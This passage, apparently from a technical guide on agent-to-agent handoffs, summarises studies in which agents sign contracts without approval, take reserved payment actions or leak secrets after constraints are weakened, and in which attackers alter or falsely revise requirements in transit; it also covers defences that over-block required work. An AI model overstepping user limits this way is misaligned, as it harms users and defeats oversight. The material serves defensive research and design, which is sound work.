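The Lisbon approval rule could reach the agent that signs contracts and still fail to stop it from signing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this kind of failure in 1,296 runs with six model configurations. Every task contained a blocker, such as a missing security approval for sending a document to a supplier. One agent read the full rules and correctly identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff, and another agent that couldn't see the full rules chose an action.

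The team used four measures:

- *Preservation*: the handoff still makes the action wait until somebody resolves the blocker.
- *Deactivation*: the handoff no longer does so, because it presents the blocker as a caveat, postpones it or omits a necessary part.
- *Completeness*: the handoff contains the stop itself, the missing condition, the person who can resolve it, and a safe alternative.
- *Forbidden action*: the last agent chooses something that the original rules prohibit.

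The researchers had the writing model change the handoff in specific ways. The examples below apply some of these changes to the Lisbon approval rule.

| Change to the handoff | Constructed example | Deactivation | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Do not sign until the user approves." | 0% | 0% |
| Leaving the duty to someone later | "Approval can be confirmed downstream." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
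| Repeating that the risk is low | "We all see this as a routine booking." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitting the stop into an existing plan | "Sign on Friday; approval is an open point." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Citing an earlier case | "The user approved a similar hall last year." | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Several rounds of summarising | "Approval pending." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarising while keeping the schema | "Status: blocked. Needed: user's approval." | 27.8% | 0% |

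Summarising damaged nearly every handoff, but leaving the duty to someone later led to almost twice as many forbidden actions as summarising did. A vague remark that approval is pending may still make an agent hesitate, whereas being told that someone else will handle the approval gives it a reason to proceed.

When the summariser kept the schema, no agent took a forbidden action in 72 runs. The schema may not fully explain this result, because the compression procedures also differed in their framing. Typed fields did not protect the other handoffs. Those handoffs had status fields and a recommended action too, but the writing model filled them with a weaker version of the rule.

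Sun and colleagues also tested repairs to damaged handoffs. Agents chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs before the repair. Adding only the missing condition, such as the fact that approval was absent, reduced this to 73.4%, while adding only an explicit stop reduced it to zero. For the Lisbon request, `"approval": "pending"` would be much weaker than a field that forbids signing until an approval exists.

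The researchers chose the rewordings, so the percentages don't measure how often agents reword rules like this on their own. They also told the last agent to trust the handoff, to stop for an explicit blocker and not to let a caveat stop it, which partly explains the stop label's success. Even with these instructions, the rate of forbidden actions over all conditions ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its thinking mode.

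### Explicit sentences and correct lists

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of explicit wording by writing the handoffs themselves. Each handoff contained the same secret, but the rule about disclosing it ranged from none to an explicit ban. In 48 cases per version, an agent then wrote a text for an audience that wasn't supposed to learn the secret. GPT-5-mini leaked it in 44 cases without a rule, 35 with "use discretion", 6 with "please consider not disclosing", and 2 with "do not disclose". The other two models showed the same pattern. Counting paraphrases as leaks raised the totals, but the large drop between "use discretion" and "please consider not disclosing" remained.

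All of these rules were written in prose, so a constraint can be explicit without a typed field. The instruction "please handle the client relationship sensitively" does almost nothing for the Lisbon user, but "do not tell any hotel who the client is" would probably work.

The team also ran a control without a handoff, in which a single agent received the full conversation, including the original rule. GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 cases and DeepSeek in 11. With a prepared handoff that stated the rule explicitly, they leaked in 2 and 1. Leaks can therefore occur without a handoff, and a good handoff can be safer than the raw conversation. A stronger model given the raw conversations leaked in only 1 of 48 cases, so the leak rate also depends heavily on the model.

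In the last of these tests, each fact had a typed list, `allowed_audiences`, and the agent had instructions to mention a fact only to audiences on that fact's list. Neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek leaked in any of 48 cases. The researchers then damaged the lists and ran the test again. The table gives the number of leaks out of 48.

| What accompanied the secret | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
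|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Explicit sentence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| List with a damaged field name | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| List with its meaning reversed | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| No rule | 43 | 39 | 36 |

A reversed list was no better than no rule. Schema validation might catch the damaged field name, but a list with the wrong audiences would still pass. Smaller errors did less harm. The two main models leaked in 2 and 3 cases when 5% of the audience labels were wrong, and in 11 and 15 cases when 30% were wrong.

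The explicit sentence did just as well as the typed fields, so the zero isn't evidence that typed fields work better. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the lists are better than clear prose. No software enforced the lists; the models read and followed them. The researchers compiled the lists by hand from the correct answers, whereas an orchestrator would have to extract them from the user's request.

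### Valid fields with the wrong contents

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) examines errors in extraction, the step in which a model reads a request and turns it into fields. Its test, OrderBench, has 300 restaurant orders with known correct answers, including some with allergies, unavailable dishes and changes that apply to only one of several portions. Four open models processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider also forcing the output to fit the schema, for a total of 2,400 calls. Each cell gives the prompt-only result first, then the result with the forced schema.

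| Model | Valid output | Entirely correct | Unsafe order accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

The strongest model's output was always valid, but about one in five of its orders contained a mistake. Enforcing the schema made no clear difference to its accuracy. For Llama and Gemma, enforcing the schema fixed the format and prevented some unsafe orders.

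When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", Qwen ordered avocado in both. It also accepted cheese sauce on fries for a customer who had asked for no dairy. An orchestrator could make the same kind of mistake with the Lisbon request by recording that all 40 guests use wheelchairs, and every field would still be valid.

Li counted an order as correct only if every detail matched, so even a missing default size was an error. GPT-OSS chose correctly between accepting, rejecting and querying an order in about 98% of cases. The models were modest for late 2026, and stronger ones would presumably do better. OrderBench shows only that a valid object can misstate the request. It doesn't compare fields with prose, because both modes asked for JSON. Li recommends a separate program that checks the object against the menu and the safety rules and stops the order if any check fails.

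### What a program can enforce

Wang and colleagues also tested enforcing the rules with a program instead of relying on the agents to follow them. With prompts and schemas alone, 58 of 288 outputs contained leaks with GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 with DeepSeek. When a program deleted a list of forbidden phrases from the handoffs before the next agent read them, none of the outputs contained those phrases.

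The outputs sometimes still conveyed the meaning. One no longer contained the words "lost their job" but included a warning not to share the person's "employment status". Two outside annotators agreed that 10 of 130 sampled outputs still revealed something. A filter at the events company could likewise remove the client's name from every email but miss a description such as "a Danish maker of insulin pens".

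Typed handoffs needed the most deletions. Two schema variants accounted for 109 of the 145 phrases the program removed, because their fields spelled out what the agent was supposed to keep private. A field such as `confidential_client_name` would do this.

Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged handoffs and instructed the last agent to check for authorisation immediately before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated. The check was an instruction to a model, not a program that could block the action, but the result shows that a late check can make up for a bad handoff. The handoff stays damaged, so another agent that later reads the same record without such a check may take a forbidden action.

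### Returning to the original request

Besides using fields or summaries, an agent or a program can go back to what the user wrote. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on 600 office tasks. In each task, the user wants some preparatory work and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, agents may check supplier payments and draft a batch, but they may not pay anybody, even though they have the tools to do so.

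Agents respected such a plain rule in more than 90% of cases, as you might expect, but how often they broke it depended heavily on how they were organised. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%. Hierarchies, where supervisors divided up the work, did so in 11.7% of tasks, rising to 19.8% with three levels of supervisors. Hierarchies also completed more tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86% for the networks. More than 70% of the losses of the user's constraint occurred at the first handoff, which in the Lisbon case is from the user's assistant to the events company.

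Using a stronger model as the orchestrator did not protect the constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped it in 44.7% of its runs, the highest rate of any model working with copies of itself. These all-Sol teams still rarely took a reserved action, because the copies that received the poor handoffs were cautious. When Sol supervised the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano instead, the rate of reserved actions in hierarchies rose from 1.0% to 24.9%. An A2A orchestrator usually has no information about which model the receiving agent runs, so it can't rely on the receiver to be cautious.

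Xu and colleagues compared two defences. Both used a typed policy that stated, for each tool, what an agent could do with it and whether it could do so now, after approval or never. A monitor checked every call against the policy. The defences differed in where the policy came from:

- In the *Source* version, a separate agent derived the policy once from the user's original request and kept it outside the chain of agents.
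- In the *Chain* version, each agent passed the policy on to the next and could make it stricter but never looser.

Chain prevented all reserved actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls and reduced completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents couldn't foresee what later agents would need, so they restricted too much. Source blocked at most 3.5% of the required calls and reduced completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. It reduced reserved actions with every model configuration, though not to zero, and increased token use by 6.6% to 19.3%.

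Both defences used typed rules and a monitor, so this result supports taking rules directly from the user's request rather than having each agent rewrite them. In the main runs, the test software automatically approved every confirmation request, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a real user would have to step in. The constraints also never changed during a task.

This defence is harder to apply over A2A because the orchestrator can't see the tools the events company's agent calls. Either the company would have to run the monitor itself, using a copy of the user's request, or the orchestrator could keep the power to sign, and check only the signing step.

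Any orchestrator can at least forward the user's original wording alongside its own version of the task. The Lisbon request has only 62 words, so including it adds very little to the message, and it lets a later agent notice that "at most" has become "around". None of these experiments tested forwarding alone, and the control without a handoff shows that an agent can read the original rule and still break it.

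Forwarding the original wording can also reveal things the receiving agent shouldn't know, such as the client's name, or pass on a request that is out of date. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that models solved fewer tasks when they had to work out the final request from a conversation in which it changed than when they received it directly. Keeping an explicit record of the requirements still in force raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. The forwarding agent therefore has to send any corrections from the Lisbon user along with the original wording.

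### A choice for each part of the Lisbon request

It makes sense to use a typed field where a program will read the value, a clear sentence where an agent must use judgement, and both where a mistake would be serious. The table is for cases where the orchestrator also forwards the user's wording, except for anything confidential.

| Part | Best form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A sentence; add a field only if software uses it to route the task | Facts survived even a 25-word limit |
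| City, dates, headcount and price cap | Typed fields, compared with the original before sending | A program can check every quote, but a valid number may be wrong |
| Step-free access | A typed list of areas, plus a sentence | A program can find a missing area, and an agent can ask about the ones nobody listed |
| Station preference | A sentence with the whole trade-off; fields if a program ranks the venues | Models often mishandle conditions that apply to only part of a request |
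| Approval rule | An explicit stop in both forms, and a program that blocks the signing tool | A caveat may not stop an agent, and a signature is hard to undo |
| Confidentiality rule | No client name in the handoff, an explicit sentence, and a filter for the name as a backstop | A filter misses indirect clues |
| Test of success | Typed conditions where a program can check them, otherwise a sentence | A judgement call; none of these experiments tested it |
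| Purpose | The user's own words | An agent can use it for questions that no field anticipates |

If the handoff has to be short, the orchestrator should cut the workshop description before any of the approval or confidentiality rules. It should also include the hold on signing in its instruction to the agent handling the contract, even if an earlier message already contains it.

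## Checking and signing a list of requirements

The price cap and the approval rule protect the Lisbon user only if they are still correct when a program tests them. A model may turn the user's sentence into the wrong condition, or another agent may change the condition while passing it on. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues tested a handoff that addresses both problems. It uses a requirement manifest, which pairs every condition with a quotation from the request.

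### From the request to the decision

In their experiment, the orchestrator is the only agent that reads the user's request. It writes a handoff for two workers, which each propose part of the decision, and for a merger, which combines the proposals. With a signed manifest, the process works like this:

1. The orchestrator copies each mandatory requirement word for word from the request and writes a predicate for it.
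2. Ordinary code drops every item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request. It also drops items whose predicates don't follow a small grammar of comparisons, sums and logical words such as "and", "not" and "if".
3. The code adds the task's identifier and puts the manifest into a canonical form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
4. The code signs those bytes with a secret key that no model sees.
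5. Before the workers start, the code checks the signature. If the manifest has changed, the system stops.
6. The merger produces a decision, and the code tests it against every predicate.
7. If the decision fails, the merger sees the quotations it violated and gets one attempt at a repair. If the new decision also fails, the system abstains, which means that it takes no action.

The main runs used one secret key for both signing and checking. That would be awkward between companies, because anyone who can check these signatures can also forge them. Chen and colleagues later replayed all 832 signature checks with a secret and public key pair for each orchestrator and got the same verdicts.

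### Three Lisbon requirements

A manifest for three of the Lisbon requirements could look like this:

```json
{
  "items": [
    {
      "id": "M1",
      "source_quote": "It must cost at most 6,000 euros in total",
      "predicate": { "op": "le", "variable": "total_eur", "value": 6000 }
    },
    {
      "id": "M2",
      "source_quote": "Don't sign anything before I approve it",
      "predicate": {
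        "op": "implies",
        "if": { "op": "eq", "variable": "sign_contract", "value": 1 },
        "then": { "op": "eq", "variable": "user_approved", "value": 1 }
      }
    },
    {
      "id": "M3",
      "source_quote": "don't name the client",
      "predicate": { "op": "eq", "variable": "client_named", "value": 0 }
    }
  ]
}
```

Suppose the merger proposes a hall at 6,200 euros and doesn't intend to sign anything yet. M2 passes, but M1 fails because the limit is 6,000. The merger gets its proposal back with the user's words about the limit. If it then switches to a hall at 5,800 euros, the decision passes, but if it proposes one at 6,100, the system abstains and the user is left without a hall.

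M2 works only if `user_approved` comes from a record that the user's own software writes. If the events company's agent can set it to 1, the agent can approve its own contract. The program also has to run before the signing, because the predicate doesn't check when the approval was given and would accept one that arrived after the contract was signed.

No simple predicate captures the confidentiality rule. Before a program can check `client_named`, somebody has to decide whether an email identifies the client, and if the agent fills in the field itself, the program only confirms the agent's own account. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) found that models often overlook this problem. Rhodes asked four models which conditions a fixed procedure could settle. On the rules of a working credit agent, they wrongly assigned between 29% and 71% of the conditions that need judgement to a program,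 and a newer reasoning model did so for 92%. There were only 24 such conditions, so the percentages are rough. Rhodes proposes rejecting any check that depends on a field the agent can write. Under that proposal, M3 would go to a person or a separate model that reads the outgoing emails.

### Six forms of handoff

Chen and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They generated 48 synthetic tasks about IT access, financial approvals and new suppliers. Each task has three settings with a few permitted values, two mandatory requirements, some preferences and some irrelevant sentences. A program can therefore score every decision exactly. The preferences always conflict with one of the requirements, so an agent that loses this requirement and follows the preferences will break it.

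Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played all the roles. The experiment tested six forms of handoff under five conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs. One condition had no adversary, and in another a model shortened the handoff. In the other three, an attacker changed a requirement on its way to the other agents, sent a worker a false revision of it, or falsely told the merging agent that it was optional. An *unsafe commit* is a decision that takes effect even though it breaks a requirement.

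| Handoff | Who checks the decision | Unsafe commits, no adversary | Correct decisions, no adversary | Unsafe commits, requirement changed in transit | Unsafe commits, all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Nobody | 62.5% | 37.5% | 91.7% | 75.7% |
| JSON | Nobody | 56.2% | 43.8% | 91.7% | 69.4% |
| JSON with a checker | A model | 18.8% | 35.4% | 52.1% | 29.2% |
| Unsigned manifest | A program | 14.6% | 47.9% | 79.2% | 35.4% |
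| Signed manifest | A program | 14.6% | 43.8% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Signed manifest with the correct requirements supplied | A program | 0% | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |

Under attack, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with JSON to 9.0% with the signed manifest. Part of that drop was guaranteed, because a changed manifest can't pass the signature check. In the other two attack conditions, where the manifest arrived intact, unsafe commits still fell from 58.3% to 13.5%. This improvement came from testing the decision, not from the signature.

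Without an adversary, the signed manifest and plain JSON led to exactly the same share of correct decisions. The manifest reduced unsafe commits because the system abstained in 39.6% of runs. In most of those runs, the JSON version would have gone ahead with a bad decision. When a requirement changed in transit, the system with the signed manifest refused to act in 97.9% of runs and made no correct decisions. For a payment or a contract, refusing is usually better than risking a bad decision, but it also lets an attacker stop the Lisbon booking by changing a requirement.

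### Smaller benefits with other models

Qwen3-8B was bad at these tasks, so there were many violations to prevent. The team repeated part of the experiment with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b on 36 tasks each. It also ran an exploratory test of GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, on 12 tasks. The table shows the results without an adversary.

| Model | Unsafe commits, JSON | Unsafe commits, signed manifest | Correct decisions, JSON | Correct decisions, signed manifest |
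|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 8.3% | 100% | 91.7% |

The other three models rarely broke a requirement after a JSON handoff, and the manifest made them slightly worse. When the orchestrator wrote a wrong predicate, the program enforced it. The differences are small in absolute terms (one run in 12 for GPT-5.6-luna), and the team didn't test them for significance.

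The loss of correct decisions is larger with gpt-oss-20b, but a better implementation might avoid some of it. In 8 of the 36 tasks, the model produced no usable manifest. The code dropped every item in five of these tasks and couldn't read the model's output format in the other three.

These models did need the signature when a requirement changed in transit. Depending on the model, 58.3% to 100% of the JSON runs ended in an unsafe commit, compared with none of the runs with a signed manifest.

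### A program and a model as checkers

To compare the two kinds of checker, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge the same decisions as the program, using the same manifest. The model's verdicts did not affect the run. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the program flagged 78.7% and the model 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions, the program's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's.

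A stronger model, or a better prompt, might have narrowed the gap. The other models broke too few requirements for a useful comparison.

The program missed the remaining 21.3% because the manifests were wrong. It evaluates predicates without error, but it can't flag a violation of a requirement that isn't in the manifest. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents' work, says that all such checks give the same answer every time but let through any error that the predicate doesn't express. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct requirements instead of letting the model extract them, Qwen3-8B had no unsafe commits in any condition.

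### Errors that get a valid signature

A signature shows who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it matches the request. Suppose the orchestrator quotes "at most 6,000 euros" correctly but writes 60000 in the predicate. The code finds the quotation in the request and signs the manifest. The program then accepts the hall at 6,200 euros under a valid signature.

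The quotation check caught few of Qwen3-8B's errors. In the runs without an adversary, the model extracted 149 items, and the code dropped three for an inexact quotation and seven for an invalid predicate. Of the remaining 139, 54 were preferences the model had made mandatory. In the Lisbon case, the same error would turn "Choose one near the station" into a strict requirement, even though the quotation would be accurate.

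In a further test, the team corrupted the requirements before the orchestrator extracted and signed them. Unsafe commits with a signed manifest rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In all of these unsafe commits, the manifest was already wrong when the code signed it. The quotation check did not prevent them because it compares the manifest with the request as the orchestrator received it.

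### Checks before signing

Chen and colleagues propose eight rules for the step between extraction and signing, and they tested six of them as a program. A mandatory item must quote a word of obligation, such as "must" or "never". Every sentence in the request that contains such a word needs an item in the manifest, and an exception must stay attached to the rule it modifies. If any check fails, the program does not sign the manifest.

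The team applied these checks to 240 recorded runs.

| Model | Unsafe commits after corruption, without the checks | With the checks | Harmless requests refused | Change in correct decisions on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% | −8.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% | −2.8 points |
| gemma-4-12b | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% | 0 points |

Of the 22 harmless requests that the checks refused with Qwen3-8B, only four would otherwise have ended in a correct decision. Seven would have ended in an unsafe commit and 11 in no decision.

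The zeros are a best case, however, because the team designed the checks after seeing the results of the corruption test and took some of the words the checks search for from its own test material. The list of obligation words includes "must" and "never" but not "don't". For the Lisbon request, a manifest without the approval and confidentiality rules would look complete, and one that included them would fail, because the quoted rules contain no word on the list. A manifest could also omit step-free access undetected, because that requirement shares a sentence with the price cap and the completeness check passes once an item quotes any part of that sentence.

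Adding "don't" to the list would fix one of these problems, but users have many ways to forbid something. Another proposed rule, which the team didn't test, is to show the user any requirement that authorises an irreversible or external action and ask for confirmation. This seems more promising for a short request. The assistant could translate the predicates back into plain English, and the Lisbon user would probably notice "The total must not exceed 60,000 euros".

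### What A2A signs

Agent cards are the only core objects in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* with a field for signatures. Under the specification, a provider may sign its card, and a client should verify at least one signature before trusting the card. To sign a card, the provider's software removes the `signatures` field, puts the rest into a canonical form and signs the result, much as Chen and colleagues' code does with a manifest.

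Messages, parts and artifacts have no field for a signature or a checksum. The events company can prove that nobody has altered its list of skills, but the orchestrator has no standard way to prove the same about the price cap, nor does the company have one for the quotes it sends back.

A2A requires encrypted connections in production, but these protect a message only between one agent and the next. When the events company's agent delegates part of the search to a hotel's agent, it opens a new connection and can send a different price cap. If it forwarded a manifest signed by the orchestrator, the hotel's software could verify the cap with the orchestrator's public key.

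A signed card can be misleading in the same way as a signed manifest. Ghumare points out that a client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a study of how cards can mislead orchestrators, adds that a correctly signed card may contain deceptive claims about what the agent can do. Signed payment mandates have this limit too, because the signature covers the purchase but not the reasoning that led to it.

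Two companies could add a signed manifest to A2A through an extension and send it in a data part. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar, using the same canonical form that A2A uses for cards. One drawback is that no agent along the way may summarise or translate the manifest, even if the meaning stays the same. In the experiment, shortening the handoff invalidated only 2.1% of signed manifests, but the model that shortened it was told to keep the format.

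The orchestrator also can't make the events company run the test on the final decision. But even without a signature, it can compare the quotes it gets back with its own copy of the manifest. The signature matters for agents further down the chain, and for a later dispute about what the orchestrator asked for.

### Stronger models and open-ended work

Chen and colleagues didn't test any leading model. Protection against changes in transit should carry over to them, because it depends on code and cryptography. The benefit without an adversary probably won't, since it was already absent in the three models that made few mistakes. The main uncertainty for a strong model is how reliably it can turn a request into predicates.

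*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) suggests that leading models still had difficulty translating rules faithfully into formal logic in early 2026. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated Texas traffic and wildlife rules into formal logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A program found the two logical versions equivalent for only 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. When Claude diagnosed which translation had gone wrong and the models redid it, the figure rose to between 85.3% and 94.7%.

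These percentages measure accuracy only indirectly. A mismatch may come from an error in the translation back into English, and two versions can agree because both omit the same condition. The rules that were hard to repair are more informative. Many had exceptions, or a numerical limit that depended on something else. The Lisbon preference for a hall near the station has such a limit, which depends on the price of the cheapest acceptable hall.

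Newer models may well do better, and accuracy doesn't depend only on size. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) reports that a small model trained to translate policies into logic was more accurate than much larger models that were only prompted.

Longer requests are harder in any case. Chen and colleagues' tasks have two mandatory requirements each, and the Lisbon request has seven. If a model extracted each requirement correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every requirement right in 90% of Chen and colleagues' tasks but in only 70% of requests like the Lisbon one. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports that a model-based system missed 28 of 71 requirements in a set of informal technical specifications.

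It is also unclear how much of a typical request can be turned into predicates. In the workflows that *Lean4Agent* (2026) examined, programs and other tools could check 1,302 of 1,460 conditions. The other 158 needed a model's judgement, for example on whether there was enough evidence that a software fix was comprehensive. But somebody had already broken these workflows down into separate conditions. The Lisbon user wrote six sentences, and the last one, about the guests in wheelchairs, isn't a condition. A hall can pass every predicate in the manifest and still have a ramp too steep for those guests.

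## Passing a task on: identity, permissions and budgets

The events company's agent may not do the whole Lisbon search itself. It might ask a hotel's agent which halls are free, or split the job between its own subagents. In A2A, each delegation is an ordinary new task, and the events company's agent, which has been the server so far, becomes the client of the next agent.

### A new task on another server

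Suppose the events company asks a hotel's agent about a hall. The hotel's server generates a new task identifier. It normally assigns the `contextId` too, as Microsoft (2026) explains in an account of passing context between its own agents. The two tasks could look like this:

| | Task at the events company | Task at the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The user's assistant | The events company's agent |
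| `id` | `task-venue-1` | `task-hotel-7` |
| `contextId` | `ctx-workshop` | `ctx-204` |
| Request | The Lisbon request | "Do you have a hall for 40 people on 12 and 13 March 2027?" |

A2A has no core field that names the parent task or the user behind it. The `referenceTaskIds` field can't mark a task as the parent, and the hotel can't look up `task-venue-1` anyway. Only the events company's own records connect the two tasks.

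The orchestrator probably couldn't read the hotel's task even if it had the identifier. A2A requires a server to check the caller's access on every task operation, as AGNTCY points out, and the hotel's client is the events company, not the orchestrator.

This separation follows from A2A's principle of opaque execution. But the Lisbon user's confidentiality rule applies to every agent that writes to a hotel, and the user has no record of which agents those are.

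Some developers add the missing link themselves. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, the reference for a product that sends A2A messages through a message broker, adds the name of the delegating agent and the depth of the call. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an individual's Internet-Draft and not a standard, proposes cryptographic proof of which agent started which.

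### How Eon passed on the user's identity

Eon, the cloud data company that adopted A2A for three specialist agents, encountered the problem of the missing user in production. Its assistant, Buzz, uses a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts to answer questions. About twenty of Buzz's specialists run inside one service. Three had to run outside it: an agent with production credentials that Buzz shouldn't hold, an agent that manages a company's data definitions, and any agent a customer builds for itself. Rachel Neriya Schifter described the results for the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

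The right answer to a question can depend on who asks it. "Active customer", for example, may mean one thing to a sales team and another to a support team. Without the person's identity, the receiving agent answers as a service account. Eon's team put the identity into the context identifier, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The receiving agent splits this string and reads the data catalogue with the user's own token, so the answer fits the user's role.

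This works because Eon owns both agents. Another company's server might ignore the structure of the string. Under version 1.0, clients shouldn't supply their own context identifier unless they understand how the server will process it, though Eon was still on version 0.3. The string doesn't prove who the user is, since a faulty client could write a colleague's name in it, so the protection comes from the user's token.

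The other gap was provenance, a record of where an answer came from. If Buzz reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a second person needs to know which data the figure comes from and what counted as a success. A2A doesn't carry enough of this information to check the answer, so the team wrote an extension that sends a `DataContext` envelope with the text. A Lisbon quote of 5,400 euros has the same problem after passing through two agents. The user can't check it without knowing which hotel gave the figure, when, and whether it included VAT.

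Eon also added a switch that sets whether the orchestrator may choose an agent by itself or use it only when a person names it. Another addition was a guard on every web address a customer supplies, because a malicious address could make Eon's server contact systems on its internal network.

Despite these gaps and further trouble in production, Schifter would choose A2A again. Eon's software reads an agent's capabilities from its card at runtime, so a customer can add an agent by pasting in an address and credentials. Schifter thinks Eon could have built most of the rest itself.

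### Permissions outside the model

Knowing who the user is doesn't settle what an agent may do for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether they may take the requested action.

The events company might have a credit account with the hotel that lets its agent sign contracts for any customer. If the agent misreads a message and signs, the hotel receives a properly authenticated request from a company it trusts, even though the Lisbon user hasn't approved anything. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

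A program outside the model can prevent this by refusing the call. AGNTCY's identity software already lets an administrator write rules for an agent by tool name. A rule can allow a tool, deny it or require a person's approval. The software checks the rule at each call, so a change can take effect at the next call. AGNTCY calls this *standing authority*, because it belongs to the agent whatever its task. An agent allowed to place holds on hotel rooms could place one for the Lisbon workshop or for a customer who never asked for one.

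*Task-bound authority* would apply to one piece of work. Based on an illustration by AGNTCY, a token for the Lisbon hold might contain this:

```json
{
  "sub": "lisbon-user",
  "act": {
    "sub": "events-company-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "users-assistant" }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-hotel-7" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "agentic_task",
      "actions": ["place_hold"],
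      "locations": ["https://hotel.example/bookings"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the user the agents are acting for. The nested `act` entries record the chain of agents, with the current one first. The hotel could therefore see who the request was made for and refuse to accept the token for another task or for signing a contract. A complete token would also have an issuer, a signature, an expiry time and a way to prove that the sender is its rightful holder. An opaque identifier such as `lisbon-user` is enough here, since the hotel doesn't need the person's name to place a hold.

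AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet, and A2A doesn't define them. Even permission an agent gets through A2A's "auth required" state doesn't automatically cover later messages on the same task. If the Lisbon user approves a hold on Monday, the hotel's agent can't assume on Tuesday that it may place another.

### Credentials that can only become narrower

When the events company's agent delegates to a subagent, it should be able to hand over less authority than it has, and the subagent shouldn't be able to undo the restriction. Security engineers call this *attenuation*. One way to achieve it is a *macaroon*, a type of credential that researchers at Google introduced in 2014. It uses a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key:

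```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "booking account 318")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "Lisbon hotels only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "no payments")
```

The booking service keeps the key *k* to itself and gives the events company's agent `s0`. The agent computes `s1` and `s2` without contacting the service, then gives the subagent `s2` together with the list of restrictions. The subagent can add another restriction in the same way. It would need `s1` to remove "no payments", and nobody can work out `s1` from `s2`. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from *k* and tests every restriction on the list.

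The booking service still has to interpret "Lisbon hotels only" correctly. A restriction also stays in force even if it was added by mistake. If the events company's agent adds "no payments" and the user later approves a deposit, that agent has to give the subagent a new credential.

Tokens can also become out of date. If a token permits spending up to 6,000 euros and the user then lowers the cap to 5,000, a server that reads only the token will still accept a payment of 5,800 until the token expires or somebody revokes it. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) object to ordinary OAuth tokens, the usual way to give one program access to another, partly because their contents are fixed once issued. OAuth also needs several nested tokens when agents delegate repeatedly.

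Ibrahim and Li treat a delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". A central program stores the delegations as links between users, agents and resources, and checks the conditions when an agent tries to act. Each link must have a narrower scope than the one before it. In the Lisbon case, the program could apply the lower cap at the next payment without replacing any tokens. But every payment would then depend on a program that both companies must trust and be able to reach.

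### The overlap rule in "Bounded Agents"

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives an exact rule for narrowing. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and pairs of actions that may not both occur in one session (X). Each agent's scope is the overlap of the previous agent's scope and the scope of its own role:

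```
S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) ⊓ S_role(p_i)

S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

Permissions survive only if they are in both scopes, while prohibitions add up. Infrastructure outside the model computes the result. For a subagent that searches for the Lisbon hall, it might be:

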